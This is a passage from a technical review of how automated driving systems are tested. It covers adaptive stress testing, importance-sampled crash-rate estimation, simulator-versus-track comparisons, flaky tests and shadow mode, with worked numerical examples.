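If the gap must always be at least 2 m, a run in which it shrinks to 3.5 m has a robustness ρ of 1.5, and one in which it shrinks to 0.8 m has a robustness of −1.2. For "always", robustness is the margin at the worst moment of the run, and for "eventually" it is the margin at the best moment. When two conditions are joined by "and", the smaller margin counts, and when they are joined by "or", the larger one does. The aim of the search is to push ρ below zero.

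Suppose the rule also requires a speed below 14 m/s, and the car in the 3.5 m run reaches 13 m/s. The margins are 1.5 m for the gap and 1 m/s for the speed. The speed margin is the smaller number, so the search would try to make the car go faster, even though comparing metres with metres per second is arbitrary. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each margin by a typical scale for that quantity. With scales of 10 m and 2 m/s, the margins become 0.15 and 0.5, and the search tries to shrink the gap instead. The choice of scales therefore influences which failures the search finds first.

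Taking minimums also makes ρ awkward to optimise. Because ρ depends only on the worst moment of the run, a change elsewhere often has no effect, and a small change can make a different moment the worst one. Testers therefore tend to use search methods that need the value of ρ but not its slope. Evolutionary search is one such method, so a single test can be both falsification and evolutionary search.

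The main attraction of falsification is that the same formula scores each test and determines whether the system passes. But the seriousness of a violation depends on the rule that the formula expresses.

### Adaptive stress testing

Some traffic failures cannot be eliminated, so engineers also want to know which ones are most likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a search for the most probable path to a failure, applied to an aircraft collision avoidance system. A learning agent controls everything in the simulation that would otherwise be random, and it earns the highest reward for causing a failure through likely events.

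Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car that approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph. At each step the agent sets how each pedestrian accelerates and how large the errors in the car's measurements are. Its reward has three parts:

- a collision ends the run and costs nothing
- each step before that costs log(1 + M), where M measures how far the agent's choice departs from normal pedestrian movement and sensor noise
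- a run without a collision costs 10,000, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end.

The penalty per metre helps the agent early on, when it has not yet caused a collision and needs to learn which runs came close to one.

The driver was a simple car-following formula, not a trained network. The researchers adapted it to stop for pedestrians in the road, but it ignored anyone still on the kerb. The agent used this weakness to find collisions in all three set-ups, two with one pedestrian and one with two. An agent based on deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and it needed fewer simulation steps.

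The search may not find the most likely failure. A single violent movement with M = 9 has a penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.3, while nine slightly unusual ones with M = 1 have a total penalty of 9 × log 2 ≈ 6.2, so the agent chooses the violent one. Under the bell curve that Koren and colleagues use for pedestrian movement, the nine small deviations are far more probable. They do call their measure a proxy for probability. The bell curve is also a simplification, since it assumes that pedestrians on average keep walking as they were, whatever the car does.

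The deep-learning version needed access to the simulator's internal state and a separate run for each starting condition. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) later removed both requirements in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the method tended to produce unavoidable failures and rediscover the same types of failure. They added knowledge about driving to the reward, which led the agent to a wider range of failures. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures in one system that do not occur in another. This would help engineers find out what a software update has made worse.

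### Finding different failures

Rediscovering the same failure is a general problem. Once a search has found one way to cause a crash, small variations of that case also score highly, so the program can spend the rest of its time on them.

*BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) rewards new behaviour as well as danger. It divides each drive into one-second windows and describes each window by statistics of the car's motion, such as the mean and variance of its speed. It then sorts the windows into ten clusters of similar behaviour, so a drive becomes a sequence of cluster numbers. To compare two drives, it counts the positions where the sequences differ, adds the difference in length and divides by the longer length. For example, 1-1-1-2-2 and 1-1-3-3-2-2-2 differ in two of the first five positions and by two in length, so their distance is 4/7 ≈ 0.57.

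The program keeps a passed case for further variation if its distance from every earlier drive exceeds 0.4, or if it came closer to failure than the case it was derived from. The program makes small changes to cases that often lead to failures and gives other vehicles entirely new routes in unpromising ones.

Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 6.0 in the LGSVL simulator on four driving tasks. They ran each method for 12 hours, five times per task. They counted a failure whenever Apollo collided, touched a line it should not cross or did not reach its destination, then sorted the failures by hand according to what the car did and why. The table gives the average number of failures per 12-hour run, followed by the number of distinct kinds.

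| Task | Random testing | Search for danger only | Danger and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at a junction | 37.8 / 6.2 | 68.8 / 6.0 | 63.6 / 9.4 |
| Left turn at a junction | 34.4 / 4.8 | 87.8 / 4.6 | 78.0 / 8.0 |
| Following a lane | 15.6 / 4.4 | 58.8 / 4.0 | 50.2 / 5.6 |
| Changing lanes | 38.6 / 4.8 | 66.0 / 3.4 | 51.6 / 5.6 |

(The paper prints 61.6 failures in the last cell, but its components add up to 51.6.)

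In all four tasks, searching for danger alone found far more failures than random testing but slightly fewer kinds of failure. A team that judged its tools by the number of failures would have chosen the least informative one. Across all runs, the full method found 16 kinds of failure and random testing found 10. Two established search tools, AVFuzzer and SAMOTA, found 12 and 8 respectively, so SAMOTA did worse than random testing.

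In some of the failures, Apollo treated slow vehicles as stationary and hit them. In others, it overtook in the oncoming lane even though the neighbouring lane in its own direction was empty. The researchers bypassed perception, where Apollo mainly uses neural networks, so these faults lie in prediction, planning or control.

### From failures to causes

Even different kinds of behaviour can have the same cause, and engineers repair causes. Kim and colleagues first reduced their 520 failures to 156 cases, using the type of failure, the vehicles' states and the planner's internal messages. They then traced these cases to 15 causes.

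One cause accounted for 50 failures in which Apollo missed a turn after failing to change lanes. The planner permits a lane change only if the distance between the lane centres is no more than half the combined width of the two lanes, plus 0.3 m. For lanes 3.5 m wide the limit is 3.8 m, but on this map the measured distance was 3.88 m, so Apollo abandoned the lane change. The group fixed this cause and three others, and the failures disappeared without apparent side effects.

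That diagnosis relied on readable code and on error messages written by programmers. With an end-to-end system, engineers can still group failures by what the car did, but they have to infer the causes through further experiments. Retraining the network is also less precise than correcting a threshold, and engineers would have to check whether it had changed the car's behaviour in other situations.

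### A search on two learned drivers

Naziri and Stocco tested their near-miss tool on InterFuser and Transfuser, which use trained networks to plan a path from camera images and laser scans. InterFuser also has a controller that restricts unsafe commands. They ran the tests in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, on 120 routes through one town. They left out the routes on which a system already failed.

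The tool searches each successful drive for moments when another road user came close to the car's path or crossed it. It extracts a ten-second segment around each of up to four such moments and reruns each segment in four altered versions. For comparison, the team also chose moments in two other ways: at random, and with SelfOracle, a network that flags unusual camera images. The experiment took 34,416 simulations and an estimated 215 hours. The table shows the average number of collisions over three repeats in the most productive configuration.

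| System | Random moments | SelfOracle | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 33 | 65 | 94 |
| Transfuser | 21 | 23 | 28 |

Near misses were clearly the best place to search for InterFuser but only very slightly better than random moments for Transfuser, so a search method that works well on one learned driver may achieve little on another. The team also tried every second of the InterFuser drives, which took about 43 days of computing and produced 233 collisions in ten-second pieces. The near-miss search had found 40% as many. These figures count collisions, many of which could have the same cause.

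Each collision shows that the system can fail in this way, at least in this simulator, but confirming even that requires a replay. Cheng and colleagues reran their failed cases because parts of Apollo slow down after running continuously for hours, which can cause crashes unrelated to its driving decisions.

The collision counts do not show how often the system would fail in traffic. InterFuser collided in about 8% of the near-miss variants, but the tool had selected those moments because they were dangerous. Switching from random moments to near misses nearly tripled the collisions without any change to InterFuser. To estimate a crash rate from these results, a tester would need to weight them by how often each situation occurs on the road.

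The collisions also do not show that a competent driver would have avoided them. The tool can give the nearest vehicle any steering angle the simulator accepts. Its realism check ensures that vehicles fit into the scene and move in ways the simulator allows, but not that the collision was avoidable. Some of the collisions may therefore be false rejections of the kind that Li and colleagues criticise.

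### Scenarios from language and diffusion models

Zeng and colleagues build avoidability into the scenario. A language model turns a description, such as a car cutting in at a short gap, into a rule in signal temporal logic. A program checks the rule and returns any errors to the language model for correction. The traffic comes from a *diffusion model*, a network that has learned to turn random noise step by step into realistic data, here vehicle movements. A solver then changes those movements as little as possible to satisfy the rule.

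The order of these changes matters because if the solver adjusts both cars at once, it also moves the attacking car away to keep the tested car safe, and the attack disappears. The researchers therefore fix the attacker's path first, assuming that the tested car does not react. They then compute a safe response, which may begin only once the attack is visible. In one cut-in on a Californian motorway, braking at 2.8 m/s² was enough to avoid a crash. A planner that crashes there has failed to avoid an avoidable crash, but this does not prove that a competent driver would have avoided it.

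The US road safety agency NHTSA lists types of situation that commonly precede crashes. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types that the available data could represent. Its share of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher than that of a method with separately tuned weights for each type. Learned planners failed more often in the generated scenarios, which were designed to be difficult, than in the original traffic. Further training on the generated scenarios lowered one planner's failure rate in critical situations. Testing that planner afterwards would require scenarios it had not trained on.

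*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies that use generative models, mostly to create, alter or interpret scenarios. Common limitations were poor outputs, heavy computing requirements and weak performance on situations that were rare in the training data. The last limitation is a problem for testers because rare situations are the main reason for generating scenarios.

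### Penetration testing

One of the methods that Utesch and colleagues proposed is penetration testing, in which the opponent is a person who wants the car to misbehave. A dangerous reaction is more worrying if anyone can provoke it with household materials than if provoking it requires a laboratory.

Some attacks change the scene around the car, for example through altered signs, misleading lane markings or patterned clothing. Others obscure or dazzle a sensor. The oracle has to suit the attack. A car should respond to an altered sign as if the sign were intact, but a car with a covered camera should detect the problem and slow down or stop.

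Attacks can also change the image digitally after the camera has recorded it. One method in the industry review by Song and colleagues computes a single faint disturbance that misleads both steering and acceleration across many video frames. It needs access to the network's internals, so an outsider could not normally run it. The practitioners doubted that a real camera would deliver such images.

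They were more interested in a study that put a computed pattern on a simulated pedestrian's T-shirt to make an end-to-end system drive unsafely. They had seen similar problems without an attacker, when the colour of someone's clothes blended into the background and the system partly or entirely missed the person, so they saw the attack as a way to study an ordinary weakness in perception. They also valued a method that uses a diffusion model to edit lane markings while preserving the shape of the road, because it lets them disturb only the camera input and see how the rest of the system responds.

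### What practitioners would use

Sixteen of the 17 methods in that review generate critical scenarios. Eight of these rely mainly on search, four on reinforcement learning, two on generative models and two on disturbances like those above.

The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant. They found an evolutionary search that temporarily freezes the less important parameters to be highly useful for their growing scenario database. They also liked a method that trains surrounding vehicles to create risky situations together and then makes those vehicles brake or change lanes. A method that compares two versions of a system under the same changes could support their regression tests.

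A method that generates dangerous videos for several cameras seemed promising but had too many components to fit easily into existing tools. The practitioners gave low priority to a search for deadlocks, in which several automated vehicles wait for each other indefinitely, because they considered collisions more critical. That ranking is understandable, but in both Apollo studies most failures also involved a car that got stuck or did not complete its task, and a stationary robotaxi can block a junction.

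These opinions come from practitioners at one carmaker, who formed them from workshop presentations without trying the methods. They asked for a common framework for comparing the tools. The published results cannot yet be used to rank the tools, because Kim and colleagues count causes, Cheng and colleagues count kinds of behaviour, and Naziri and Stocco count collisions, each on different driving software.

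## Crash rates estimated in simulated traffic

Anyone deciding whether to put a fleet on the road needs to know how often the system would crash in ordinary traffic, which a search for failures doesn't measure. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) defines the safety of an automated vehicle as the probability of a dangerous event when the surrounding traffic varies naturally. Let *x* be everything other road users do during a run, and *p*(*x*) the probability of *x* in ordinary traffic. The crash rate μ is then the share of runs that end in a crash when a simulator draws each *x* from *p*.

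The simplest way to estimate μ is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes, but this takes a very long time. After *n* runs, the margin of error at 90% confidence, as a fraction of the estimate, is about

1.645/√(*n*μ),

where *n*μ is the expected number of crashes. To get within 30% of the true rate, a tester therefore needs about 30 crashes, however rare they are. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.26 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so 30 fatal crashes at that rate would take about 2.4 billion simulated miles.

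### Making dangerous manoeuvres more frequent

*Importance sampling* needs far fewer runs. The tester simulates traffic in which dangerous manoeuvres are more common than in reality, with probabilities *q*(*x*) instead of *p*(*x*), and corrects for this by giving each run a weight, its natural probability divided by its probability in the test:

μ ≈ (1/*n*) × (sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the runs that end in a crash).

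Suppose another car cuts in very sharply in one of every 100,000 ordinary runs, a probability of 10⁻⁵. The tester raises this to 10⁻². Of 100,000 runs, about 1,000 now contain the cut-in, and 20 of those end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 10⁻⁵/10⁻² = 10⁻³, so the estimate is 20 × 10⁻³/100,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per run, or one crash in five million runs. In ordinary simulated traffic, the tester would need about 100 million runs to see 20 such crashes.

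The correction works only if the altered traffic can produce every crash that ordinary traffic can. If no simulated driver ever runs a red light, the estimate leaves out the crashes this causes in ordinary traffic, and reweighting cannot account for them.

A less obvious problem arises when the system also crashes for a reason the tester didn't think to make more frequent. Runs without the sharp cut-in are about as common in the test as in ordinary traffic, so their weight is close to 1. A single crash among them adds 10⁻⁵ to the estimate, 50 times as much as the 20 cut-in crashes together. If such crashes happen once in a million runs, the true crash rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, but about nine in ten batches of 100,000 runs will contain none of them and give an estimate of around 2 × 10⁻⁷, a sixth of the true rate. The average over many batches is correct, but a tester who runs only one batch will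 probably get a figure that is much too low.

### Changing one car at a time

In dense traffic, dozens of drivers make a choice every second, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all those choices. If the tester altered every choice, the weights would differ by many orders of magnitude and a handful of runs would dominate the estimate. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoided this by leaving nearly all choices natural, so that the ratio for each was exactly 1, and altering only one car at a time, at dangerous moments. Most crashes need no more than one altered car. According to the US statistics they cite, crashes with one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries in 2018.

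The group, which includes some of the Michigan researchers behind the competency test, built its ordinary traffic from recordings of human drivers on highways in dry, daylight conditions. At each one-second step, the program draws one of 33 actions for every car: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations from −4 to 2 m/s². The probabilities match how often the recorded drivers chose each action in a similar situation.

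To decide which car to alter, the program scores each possible manoeuvre of each nearby car by multiplying its natural probability by the chance that it would cause a crash. Suppose a car in the next lane has a 10⁻⁴ chance of cutting in, which would cause a crash one time in ten. Its score is 10⁻⁵. A car ahead has a 10⁻³ chance of braking hard, which would cause a crash one time in 1,000, so its score is 10⁻⁶. The program therefore alters the car in the next lane. With probability ε, often 0.5, that car still behaves naturally, and otherwise it makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Here it would cut in about half the time, with a weight of roughly 10⁻⁴/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁴. Because the car behaves naturally with probability at least ε, no single choice can multiply the weight of a run by more than 1/ε.

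The tester doesn't know how a black-box system would react, so they have to estimate the chance of a crash using a model that stands in for the system. Feng and colleagues used textbook formulas for following cars and changing lanes. If the model is poor, the tester will make the wrong manoeuvres more frequent. In theory the tester then only needs more runs, but stopping too early may give an estimate that is too low, as in the cut-in example.

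The tests used two simulated drivers. One followed nearly the same formulas as the stand-in, which should have favoured the method, and the other was a network trained by reinforcement learning. Neither driver had an accident in 2,000 km of ordinary traffic. In the altered traffic, the trained driver crashed in 4.6% of its 400-metre runs. After weighting, its rates for all five types of crash agreed, within the margin of error, with those from a much longer simulation of ordinary traffic. The program had altered less than 2% of the manoeuvres of the eight nearest cars.

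### Teaching the traffic when to attack

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed ε with a neural network that learns how often the chosen car should attack. Its reward is highest when the weighted crashes vary least, because the crash-rate estimate then converges fastest.

Training such a network is hard because most driving is uneventful. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined together the dangerous ones, such as another driver running a red light (Mcity's example). In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3% of time steps. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while an identical network trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

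The table shows how many runs each method needed for a margin of error of 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, formula-based driver, highway | 43.9 million | 87,400 |
| 2021, trained driver, highway | 141 million | 23,200 |
| 2023, simulated driver, two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 |
| 2023, simulated driver, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| 2023, real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
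| 2023, real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

For the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues checked the estimate directly with 234 million simulated runs in ordinary traffic. They measured a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per run, or about 37 crashes in total. That is enough to confirm the total rate to within roughly 27%, but it is weak evidence for comparing individual types of crash.

In another version of the training, the network learned from the traffic it was generating. Crashes became far more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate, so a test that produces many crashes can still make a system look safer than it is.

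The real car was a Lincoln running Autoware on physical tracks, surrounded by vehicles that existed only in its software. The test needed few runs, 117 or 156, but its margin of error deserves some caution because it was calculated from those same runs and cannot allow for a type of crash that never occurred in them.

### The Driving Intelligence Test

Liu and colleagues use this method in the Driving Intelligence Test, the companion to their competency test. The system drives whole laps of a simulated Mcity, which has six junctions with traffic lights, three roundabouts and a stretch of main road. Situations arise from the traffic and one can lead to another, whereas a competency test stages them one at a time.

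Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes, so Liu and colleagues added human error to the simulated traffic. Each simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which leads to dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and conflicts at roundabouts. The researchers then repeatedly adjusted the probability of each kind of error and reran the simulation until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics.

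The simulated human drivers had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's crash data. Liu and colleagues had tuned the drivers' errors to crash statistics, so the match shows that the tuning worked. They also regard it as confirmation that the traffic is realistic, but it is much weaker evidence that simulated drivers make mistakes in the same circumstances as real ones. They had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

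It is also unclear how strongly they altered this traffic. The paper on the method sets ε to 3,000, which is too large to be a probability, so ε is presumably a multiplier in that paper.

Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps in about 936 hours of computing, with a lap ending early if it crashed. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or about one crash every 330 miles. The figure for human drivers is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or about one crash every 333,000 miles, so Autoware crashed roughly 1,000 times as often.

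The human rate also includes crashes that somebody else caused, so the objection about false rejections is weaker here than in the competency test. A stronger objection is that official crash records probably miss many light contacts, while the test's lowest severity class covers impacts at 0 to 5 mph. This could narrow the gap, but is unlikely to narrow it by a factor of 1,000. The figure may also understate Autoware's crash rate, because the group again bypassed perception.

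The laps exposed three faults:

- At a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path when an entering car edged slightly into its way. The replanning caused an error and Autoware stayed where it was. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other, so a set of prepared cases could easily have missed it. The group reported the fault to Autoware's developers, whose fix solved it.
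- When it had priority, Autoware did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path. This led to several crashes, especially in roundabouts.
- Autoware stopped on a green light for a car that was facing a red one, because of the prediction fault described earlier.

Only the late reaction to aggressive drivers shows up clearly in the crash rate. A car that is stuck in a roundabout or blocks a junction causes a collision only if somebody runs into it, so a low crash rate would not have ruled out those faults.

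Liu and colleagues also drove a Lincoln for several laps of the real track in simulated traffic. They describe various crashes during these laps, including one with a virtual car that ran a red light, but give no separate crash rate.

### What "unbiased" covers

Feng and colleagues (2023) call their estimates unbiased, meaning only that the altered traffic gives the same crash rate on average as the simulated ordinary traffic. They also argue that the simulated ordinary traffic represents performance in the real world because they built it from recordings, but the mathematics doesn't support that further step.

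For example, no car in the highway simulations can brake harder than 4 m/s², although tyres on a dry road allow about 7. Crashes that follow harder braking are therefore missing from both the altered and the ordinary traffic, so comparing the two would not reveal the omission. The probabilities can also be wrong. If real drivers make the sharp cut-in three times as often as simulated ones, the true crash rate from cut-ins is three times the estimate. More runs would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the estimate.

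Simulated crash rates may be more trustworthy for comparing two versions of a system than for predicting real crash rates, since both versions drive in the same flawed traffic and some of the errors should cancel out. But even the ranking could be wrong if one version is weak in situations that the simulator leaves out.

Liu and colleagues name sensor inputs and the behaviour of simulated people as sources of error. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) also raises the possibility that the controller's actions have different effects in the simulator and on the road.

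| Source of error | Example of a difference | How a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor images | Rendered rain lacks the glare of real headlights | Run perception on matching simulated and real scenes |
| Vehicle dynamics | Real brakes respond later than simulated ones | Give both cars the same commands and compare their paths |
| Other road users | Real drivers hesitate where simulated ones don't | Compare simulated traffic with recordings |

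### The same tests on physical vehicles

A direct check is to run the same test case in a simulator and on a track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a full-size automated car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They built a detailed virtual copy of the site from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, pauses and walks on. The team varied the pedestrian's starting time, the distance walked before the pause and the length of the pause.

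A search program sorted the simulated cases into safe and unsafe ones, and the team repeated some of them on the track with a pedestrian dummy. Of the repeated cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and the car hit the dummy in one run. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. These percentages are consistent with 5 of 8 and 14 of 15 cases, so the samples may well have been tiny.

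This result is useful for choosing track tests, because random cases would probably have contained far fewer dangerous ones. For estimating a crash rate, the bigger concern is that 6.7% of the cases that passed in simulation were unsafe on the track. If the same percentages applied to 1,000 simulated cases, 10 of them unsafe in simulation, track tests would produce about 6 unsafe results that the simulator had predicted and 66 that it had missed. The team picked its cases to represent distinct kinds of behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary traffic. But when nearly all cases are safe, even a small error rate among them can badly distort the estimated crash rate.

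The dummy followed a script, so this comparison mainly covers sensing, vehicle dynamics and the track equipment. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested without other road users. They trained three networks to keep a one-sixteenth-scale model car on a small track, and ran the same networks in a simulator that copied the car. They matched the virtual camera's field of view and focal length to those of the real camera and calibrated the steering.

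The model car couldn't measure its own position in the lane, so Stocco and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate it from the camera images. They took the training images from a simulator, where they knew the car's exact position, and used another network to make those images look real. They checked the estimates against positions that people had marked by hand.

The networks' steering outputs were statistically indistinguishable between the simulator and the track, but the cars' paths differed significantly, which an open-loop test would not have revealed.

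The team then ran 642 simulations in which it tried to make the networks fail. The real car failed more often and more seriously than the simulated one when the images were degraded, but less often when they were designed to fool the network. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, no single correction factor would have fixed the simulator's results. The networks' uncertainty about their output in simulation did apply to the real car to some extent. By running physical tests only where that uncertainty had been high, the team could have halved the number of physical tests.

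Neither track comparison covers how other people drive, and that can't really be checked on a track. In 2021, Feng and colleagues compared speeds and gaps from about 20,000 km of simulated highway traffic with their recordings and found them very similar. But a simulator can reproduce the usual gaps between human drivers without predicting how people will behave around a driverless car, for example if they learn that it always gives way.

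### When the same test gives different results

A simulated test can pass on one run and fail on the next although nothing in it has changed. Software engineers call such a test *flaky*. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1% to 5% of simulated test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many of the failures it found in Apollo were not fully reproducible, mainly because Apollo doesn't always react in the same way.

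*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes of inconsistent test results for a simulated robot that steers by neural network. They include physics calculations, rounding, the order in which the computer handles events, the network's response time and delays in messages between programs. Some of these would also occur in a real vehicle. If a message sometimes arrives late in the car's own software, a test that occasionally fails for that reason reveals a real weakness. A failure caused by rounding in the physics engine could not happen on the road.

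A crash rate can account for randomness by counting a case that ends in a crash in one of three repeats as a third of a crash. The 2022 test-selection study discarded such flaky cases, which was reasonable for building a clean dataset. But if only one case in a million ends in a crash, discarding 1% of cases would make a rate estimate unreliable, because the discarded cases are likely to include many of the borderline situations in which crashes happen. The estimate can also be biased if the computer slows down during a long series of runs, as happened in the Apollo study on pedestrians. This makes late reactions more common towards the end of the series, and averaging doesn't remove an error that is always in the same direction.

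The same test can also produce different results in different simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each case in several simulators and directs the search towards failures that occur across them. This filters out crashes caused by the peculiarities of one simulator. It can also filter out real failures that only the most accurate simulator reproduces, and it doesn't help if all the simulators have the same flaw.

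### Mixing fast and detailed simulators

A fast simulator can skip the camera images and use simple equations for the car's motion. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both this kind of simulator and a detailed one, with two driving systems. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a smaller version of Autoware, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner.

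Most of this agreement came from scenarios that both simulators rated as safe. Both showed a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. Overall agreement can therefore be high because most of the sample is easy. For example, if two simulators each show a failure in one of every 1,000 scenarios, but never in the same one, they still agree on 99.8% of scenarios.

Sorokin and colleagues used the paired runs to train a classifier that predicts whether the two simulators will agree on a new scenario. During a search for failures, each scenario runs in the fast simulator if the classifier predicts agreement with at least 80% confidence, and in the detailed one otherwise. The table shows the average number of failures per search confirmed by the detailed simulator, for searches of equal length.

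| Scenario | Fast only | Detailed only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Autoware Mini, cut-in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| FrenetiX, highway lane change | 6 | 16 | 44 |

The mixed search found more failures than the detailed simulator alone in all three scenarios while running 31% fewer detailed simulations. But it also missed some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of cases that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% of the pedestrian cases and 16% of the FrenetiX cases failed in the detailed one.

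This is acceptable in a search for as many failures as possible, but it would distort a crash rate. A tester could correct the rate by running a random sample of scenarios in both simulators and adding the average difference to the fast simulator's result. But because the simulators agree on so few failures, the correction might need almost as many detailed runs as a direct estimate. The study treated results from its detailed simulators, CARLA and BeamNG.tech, as correct, so the agreement figures don't measure how closely either one matches real driving.

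### Reconstructed scenes and world models

End-to-end systems make realistic images more important, because a tester can't bypass perception when one network does everything. Testers can build the virtual scene from recordings of a real place, as Fremont and colleagues did for their test site. Song and colleagues' 2025 survey lists this kind of reconstruction among the uses of generative AI. In a closed-loop test, however, the car may leave the path of the original recording. The simulator may then have to show surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the back of a parked van, and a perception error there could come from either the reconstruction or the driving system.

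A *world model* is a neural network that has learned from recordings how scenes develop. It generates the next moments from the previous ones and the car's own action. Liu and colleagues suggest that world models could supply more realistic sensor data and traffic, and name NVIDIA's Cosmos as a candidate. They have not yet used one in their test, and they consider the gap between simulation and road unsolved. A world model learns from ordinary recordings, which contain few crashes, so its output is likely to be least reliable in the seconds before a collision.

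World models also make importance sampling difficult, because it needs the natural probability of every manoeuvre the tester alters. In the highway simulations by Feng and colleagues, the program looks up this probability among 33 actions. A network that generates video usually doesn't provide it, so a tester who prompts the network to produce a dangerous cut-in has no weight to apply to the resulting crash. A workable compromise might be to use a conventional traffic model to control how everyone moves and the world model only to draw the images. The weights would then still be known, and the tester could check the images separately by running the same perception network on real and generated views of the same scene.

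## Shadow mode and driving on public roads

On a public road, the camera images, brakes and other drivers are real, so testers no longer have to ask how well a simulator copies them. The danger is also real, but developers can avoid it at first by using shadow mode, in which a human drives and the ADS makes plans without carrying them out.

### What a shadow-mode log contains

A shadow-mode test goes through these steps:

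1. The sensors send the ADS the same data as they would if it were driving.
2. Several times a second, the ADS plans a path and a speed. Nothing connects this output to the steering or the brakes.
3. A recorder stores the plan next to what the human driver did.
4. A program picks out moments when the two differ by more than a set amount, or when something unusual happened, such as hard braking.
5. Engineers judge those moments. A disagreement may mean that the ADS was wrong, that the driver was wrong, or that both choices were fine.

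Many cars can run in shadow mode on ordinary trips, so the method collects rare situations without putting anyone at extra risk. Its weakness is that it records only what happens when the human drives. Suppose a driver doing 50 km/h sees brake lights ahead and immediately brakes at 4 m/s², while the ADS plans to start braking a second later. By then, the human's car has slowed to 36 km/h. Under the ADS, it would still be doing 50 km/h and would be 2 m closer to the car in front. But the next camera image comes from the slower car, and from there the ADS may well plan the same braking as the human. In that case, the log contains one second of disagreement followed by agreement, and nobody can tell from it whether the late braking would have ended in a crash.

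*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that real driving records only one outcome for each episode, never the outcome of a different action. The researchers therefore built their benchmark in the CARLA simulator, where they could run the same world three times. The first run contains an event, such as a car emerging from a side street. The second repeats the event but changes how the tested car moves, and the third keeps the changed movement but leaves out the event. The researchers can then score a world model on how well it predicts the second run from the first. However, the other car follows a fixed script, so even this benchmark doesn't cover how a real driver would react to the changed movement.

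The usual way to fill this gap is to continue a real recording in a simulator. Waymo did this for moments when a test driver had taken over, to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) warns that such simulations predict what could have happened, not exactly what would have. Collisions are rare and often require unusual behaviour from someone, so some of the simulated collisions might never have happened. The paper suggests assigning probabilities to a range of human reactions instead of simulating one.

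Waymo relied on a similar calculation after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that according to its model a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison of reactions favours the car. But the model presumably assumes that the human was also approaching at 17 mph, and a careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time. Federal investigators are looking into how the car is meant to behave near schools, including its speed.

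### How errors grow once the system drives

A network that always steers slightly too far left can look nearly right against a recording and still leave its lane when it drives, and this can happen faster than one might expect. Suppose it turns the car 0.05° too far ten times a second, at 50 km/h. The heading error then grows by 0.5° per second, and the sideways drift after *t* seconds is about

½ × 13.9 m/s × 0.0087 rad/s × *t*² ≈ 0.06*t*² metres.

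The car is 6 cm off course after one second, about 1 m after four and over 2 m after six.

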